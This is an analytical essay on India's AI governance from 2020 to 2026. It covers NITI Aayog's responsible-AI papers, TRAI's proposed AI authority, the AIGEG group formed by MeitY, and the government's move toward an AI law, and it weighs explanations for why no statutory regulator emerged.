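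NITI Aayog went against BSA on the scope of the procurement rules. In the paper's introduction, Kant summarises the recommendation as mandating responsible practices for "any public-sector procurement of AI systems", not only for high-risk ones. Satish and Syal added that tender documents had to settle who was liable if someone used a system in violation of the principles. NITI Aayog also went against BSA on standards. The draft had recommended adopting international standards where possible, but the final version put Indian social, economic, political and cultural conditions first and kept international standards for cases where the goals were the same. These two decisions are the best evidence that the software industry did not dictate the changes.

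NITI Aayog adopted part of NASSCOM's suggestion on high-risk uses. The August paper states the German commission's principle almost word for word: "the greater the potential for harm, the more stringent the requirements". An appendix reproduces the commission's pyramid of risk levels. Of all the comments, NASSCOM's is the most likely to have influenced the text. However, Satish and Syal also looked at American and Australian models and at the AI law that the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, so they may have found the German scheme on their own.

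They did not adopt its five levels. Their own version has three rough categories:

- Where the risk is low, companies regulate themselves, perhaps with some support for transparency and complaints.
- Where the risk is unclear, the government tests the system in a "sandbox", a controlled trial under relaxed rules, or in a limited deployment.
- Where a system could violate fundamental rights, or is "highly likely to cause harm or a negative impact", the government should consider closer scrutiny and compulsory rules.

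The third category improves on the draft's definition by including fundamental rights and likelihood, but it still has no test of severity. Read literally, it would include a system that is certain to cause minor annoyance but could miss one with a small chance of causing many deaths. The paper's appendix contained a better model, a World Economic Forum scheme that sorts medical chatbots into four types by how serious the patient's condition is and how much the chatbot's information matters to the decision. NITI Aayog left the Council to identify high-risk uses with the sectoral authorities, as it had in the draft.

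IFF's request for restrictions on certain uses had no visible effect. The German pyramid and the European proposal both included bans. Satish and Syal described the European bans but did not recommend any for India.

The paper's wording on mandates also varies. In the conclusion, NITI Aayog says it is recommending "mandatory adherence" for high-risk AI and for AI that the government buys. In paragraph 4.1.8, on high-risk uses, it says only that the government "may mandate responsible AI practices". The conclusion therefore overstates how firm NITI Aayog's position is. The draft had at least linked the kind of proof to the level of risk, whereas in the August paper audits are one option among several for companies in general. The Council's tasks do not include NASSCOM's proposal to develop a market for auditors.

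Satish and Syal suggested replacing the draft's condition on AI research grants with a weaker step. The government would see how well impact statements worked elsewhere, then consider asking applicants to describe the likely impact of their work. They had some reason to be cautious, because when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, made such statements compulsory in 2020, some researchers complained that there was no clear way to predict the effects of their work. But their proposal weakened the condition on public money, since a statement is much easier to produce than a working review board.

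The final version moved a little towards SFLC.in's position on new laws. Satish and Syal accepted that legislation might be necessary as AI matured in regulated or high-risk fields. In policing, for example, they thought the Indian Evidence Act's provisions on electronic evidence did not cover the growing use of biometrics or of algorithms that predict crime, so Parliament might have to amend the act or pass a separate law.

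They also identified an existing legal protection. Judges in civil cases have to state the reasons for their findings, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that administrative authorities must give clear reasons for their orders. An official who relied on an AI system that nobody could explain would therefore risk breaking the law. This gives a citizen some grounds to challenge a decision by the state, but not one by a private company. It comes closer than anything in the draft to the account of existing law that SFLC.in had requested.

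Satish and Syal did not define the "relevant stage" at which Parliament should consider legislation. They suggested that developers could use the seven principles as a guide until the government wrote guidelines. They did not say which ministry should set up the Council, what its budget should be or when it should start.

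## Why no statutory body followed, 2021 to December 2026

No ministry appears to have set up the Council for Ethics and Technology, though the evidence is indirect. When MeitY created a group to coordinate AI policy in April 2026, it gave the group several of the Council's proposed tasks and did not mention the Council in its order. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a bulletin from an association of privacy professionals, describes the group as India's first formal top inter-ministerial body for coordinating AI policy. The Council would have consisted largely of outside experts, so in theory it could have existed alongside the group, but MeitY also appointed a new expert committee, which it would hardly have needed if the Council had been operating.

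Ministers told Parliament why they did not want an AI law. Their statements do not explain why the Council was not set up, because the government could have created an advisory body without a law. The reasons it did not do so can only be inferred.

### The 2022 paper on facial recognition

NITI Aayog kept working on responsible AI for a while. It wrote the third paper in its series, *Responsible AI for All* (2022), with the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, which had reviewed the enforcement draft. The paper applies the seven principles to Digi Yatra, a civil aviation ministry programme that uses facial recognition to confirm air travellers' identity and check their tickets.

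Digi Yatra was a fairly gentle test because it is voluntary, the travel credential stays on the passenger's phone, and the policy is to delete travel data 24 hours after departure. The police systems that the paper lists in an annex would have been a harder test, because people the police are looking for cannot opt out. Punjab's police, for example, had used one of these systems since 2018 to identify criminals in real time.

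NITI Aayog found weak points in Digi Yatra. The operators could change the deletion settings for security reasons, and they could share passenger data with any government agency. NITI Aayog wanted an ethics committee to define the security exceptions and suggested that the committee also write the rules for sharing data.

In August 2021 NITI Aayog had reduced such committees to an option, but it now called them "imperative" for facial recognition. A committee would set standards for training data and acceptable error rates, oversee the system's use, decide how people could complain and publish an annual report. Vendors would need a separate internal committee and regular outside audits. NITI Aayog also suggested an ombudsman for complaints. It had restored for this technology much of what it had cut from the enforcement draft, but it gave none of these tasks to the Council.

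NITI Aayog also wanted a data protection law "at the earliest", with a regulatory agency and penalties. It wanted the law to cover the police and other state bodies as well as companies. The government had withdrawn its 2019 bill a few months earlier and promised a new one. NITI Aayog thought bias and other risks unrelated to privacy needed separate regulation, but did not choose between voluntary codes and a statute.

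NITI Aayog later distanced itself from this study, the first practical test of its framework. The study came out again as Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Responsible AI for All* (2023), a white paper that credits Vidhi with the research and NITI Aayog with the funding. In the April 2024 version, NITI Aayog declined to vouch for the data or the methodology.

### TRAI's proposal for a statutory authority

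On 5 April 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for IT and telecommunications, told the lower house of Parliament that the government was not considering a law on AI. Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth* reports that he acknowledged ethical risks and mentioned NITI Aayog's papers in the same answer. According to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), the government hoped this position would encourage innovation and help India become a global leader in AI.

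That position changed two months later, when another minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, indicated that India would regulate AI through a proposed Digital India Act.

The clearest call for an AI regulator came from a state body, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI). In July, TRAI (2023) recommended that the government "immediately" create an independent statutory body, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. TRAI began with AI in telecoms but concluded that many of the risks lay outside any existing regulator's jurisdiction. NITI Aayog had left those risks to an advisory council.

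TRAI also trusted self-regulation much less. It wrote that voluntary schemes might lack accountability and that the government could not directly enforce them. It quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said in 2020 that he did not think any industry had ever "successfully regulated itself entirely". Microsoft belongs to BSA, the association that asked NITI Aayog to remove the references to enforcement from its draft.

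Under TRAI's plan, the authority would write regulations and sort uses of AI by risk. High-risk uses would have to meet legally binding requirements before deployment, while a simple chatbot, for example, might only have to be transparent. TRAI's examples of high-risk fields included employment and credit, so the plan would have covered both the hiring software that has no obvious regulator and the loan-scoring model in the earlier illustration. A separate advisory body would have up to 16 members, six from government departments and four from industry.

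The plan also had weaknesses. TRAI wanted to be "fully sure" that high-risk systems were safe before their release, which no test can guarantee. The authority would also have promoted the sharing and sale of data, which could conflict with protecting people from AI systems trained on that data. TRAI recommended that the government give the new authority's work to TRAI itself, arguing that too many statutory bodies cause confusion. This would have saved time, since TRAI already had staff and legal powers, but it also meant that the main official advocate of a regulator was asking for a larger role.

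TRAI sent the proposal to the Ministry of Communications on 20 July, according to the covering letter for its *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023). TRAI recommended that MeitY become the ministry responsible for AI. Vaishnaw headed both ministries and had ruled out a law three months earlier. TRAI's chairman later said that the recommendations were with the government and that MeitY had begun research projects on how to test AI, according to The Tribune's *TRAI's AI recommendations under govt review, MeitY engages academia on trustworthy AI*. The government has not created the proposed authority.

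MeitY tried a stricter approach in March 2024, when it told companies to get government permission before releasing "unreliable" AI models. According to Pattanaik's *From Guidelines to Law* (2026), the ministry backed down about two weeks later, after an industry backlash.

### The 2025 guidelines and AIGEG

MeitY settled on a different structure in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), released on 5 November. It proposed an AI Governance Group and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee for strategic oversight, and gave technical testing and safety research to an AI Safety Institute. On 19 December the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need a single AI law at that stage. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that the government planned to rely on existing laws and sectoral regulators, much as NITI Aayog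 had in 2020.

MeitY created the governance group on 13 April 2026 under a slightly longer name, the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). It did so through an office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). Vikaspedia's *India Establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for Unified National Strategy* traces the group to the 2025 guidelines and the government's Economic Survey. The Survey may be why the group has so many tasks concerning jobs.

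AIGEG resembles the Council in its work but not in its membership:

| | The Council, as proposed in 2020 and 2021 | AIGEG, as created in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | Help sectoral regulators and find gaps in their policies | Coordinate ministries and sectoral regulators, and study gaps in the law |
| Guidance | Write standards, guidelines and model tender documents | Issue guidelines to hold firms accountable under local laws |
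| International role | Represent India and other emerging economies | Develop and oversee India's position on AI governance |
| Sorting uses of AI | Identify uses that could cause significant harm | Label uses "deploy", "pilot" or "defer" according to readiness |
| Jobs | No specific task | Assess the effects of AI on work and plan for them |
| Members | Experts, civil society, industry and standards bodies | Two ministers and eight other government members |
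| Independence | Outside members, but no rule on who would appoint them | The IT minister is the chair and the ministry's top official convenes it |
| Legal basis | Not specified | An order approved by the IT minister, citing no statute |

NITI Aayog's chief executive has one of the ten seats. The sectoral regulators that the group is supposed to coordinate have none.

The experts sit on the separate committee that MeitY planned in 2025. Digital India's *Government Constitutes Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* describes it as a standing body that advises AIGEG. Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that the committee's members would come from the Indian Institutes of Technology and industry. MeitY therefore reversed NITI Aayog's design, in which experts would have run the Council with the government's help.

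This has a practical advantage if AIGEG finds a gap in the law, because the minister who could propose a bill already chairs the group, whereas the Council would have had to persuade him. However, the government is a large user of AI, and AIGEG has no outside members to question that use. Pattanaik describes a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a state computer system had confused her late husband with a car owner of a similar name. No law required an official to check. An ethics committee of the kind in the enforcement draft would have had to ensure she could complain, but AIGEG's terms of reference give her no way to do so.

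This method of sorting AI uses also gives people weaker protection. AIGEG is to judge readiness by the available data and skills, the legal framework and the capacity to help workers adjust. The list omits harm to the people subject to a system's decisions, although the group could consider it when it looks at the legal framework or studies emerging risks.

Like the proposed Council, AIGEG is not a statutory body. It can issue guidelines, but a firm that ignores them faces a penalty only if it has also broken a law. The minister could change or abolish the group with another order.

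### The move towards an AI law

The government's position began to change soon afterwards. In late April, Aryan reported that officials expected AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework for every AI company operating in India. One official told him that AI posed different challenges from those covered by the rules for internet companies.

In February, MeitY had already amended those rules to cover AI-generated content, requiring platforms to remove such material within three hours when a court or competent authority flagged it. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, said on 3 July that existing law had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports him saying that his ministry could prepare a draft, but that he could not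 comment on when a law would come out.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would form the basis for regulation and that safety was the most important point, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper would also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and retraining for workers. He still expected the industry to take "primary responsibility", and said that law could not regulate AI without technical solutions. Two weeks later, at a conference in Delhi, he went further and said that the risks of AI now warranted a law. Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language news outlet, also described the coming consultation as being about legislation.

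Vaishnaw also announced that only companies on a government-approved list will be able to bid for government AI projects, at both central and state level, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). Like NITI Aayog's procurement plans, this relies on government purchasing instead of a new law. But it seems to screen companies rather than each system, as the ethics committees would have done, so an approved company could still sell the state a loan-scoring model that is unfair to women.

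The consultation paper did not appear within the month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported on 6 December that the ministry attributed the delay to progress in the most capable AI systems. The reason is plausible, since a paper written around deepfakes could date quickly, but AI is unlikely to slow down while the ministry finishes its draft. Whether the paper will propose a regulator is still unknown. Vaishnaw's emphasis on industry suggests that a powerful regulator is not his first choice, though a law with binding duties would need someone to enforce it.

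### Four possible explanations

NITI Aayog had proposed an advisory body from the start, so the draft gave Parliament nothing to enact. This explains why the draft did not lead to a regulator. It does not explain the next five years, because TRAI gave the government a detailed plan for a statutory authority in 2023 and that did not lead to one either. It also does not explain why the Council was not created, since an advisory body should have been easier to set up.

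The division of power within the government better explains why the Council was never created. NITI Aayog could perhaps have convened a panel of its own, but standard tender terms and guidance for regulators needed a ministry's backing. MeitY had won the lead on AI two months before the enforcement draft came out, and the August 2021 paper did not assign the Council to MeitY or anyone else. When MeitY wanted a coordinating body in 2026, a short order and its own minister's approval were enough. The Council was therefore probably not created mainly because no ministry with the means to create it wanted it enough. The division of power explains the lack of a regulator less well, since MeitY could have drafted a bill whenever ministers asked for one.

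The slow progress of the data protection law may help explain why no statutory body followed in the early years. In its 2021 papers, NITI Aayog had relied on that law to deal with privacy, and TRAI wrote in July 2023 that no framework for responsible AI would be effective unless India dealt with privacy comprehensively. Many of the companies and groups that TRAI consulted wanted Parliament to pass the data law first. Parliament did so in August 2023, but no AI law followed. In December 2025 the government cited data protection law as one reason India could manage without an AI law. The delay cannot explain why there was still no statutory body after 2023, and the government never needed the data law to set up an advisory council.

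The best-supported explanation for the lack of a regulator is the one ministers gave, that existing law was good enough and a new one might hold back innovation. They ruled out an AI law in April 2023 and again in December 2025. The events of 2026 also support this explanation. The government began to plan legislation once ministers and officials said that existing law was no longer enough, even though NITI Aayog had gained no new powers and the data protection law was already three years old.

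Ministers' public statements may not fully explain why no statutory body followed. The retreat of March 2024 shows that industry could get MeitY to change course within weeks. Ministers were also willing to impose binding rules on AI, as they did for deepfakes, if they could do so under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Pattanaik points out that a single ministry writes these rules without a vote in Parliament and can reverse them as easily as it issues them. This arrangement suits a ministry that is unsure how strict to be, and it may have made MeitY less eager to hand the work to an independent regulator.
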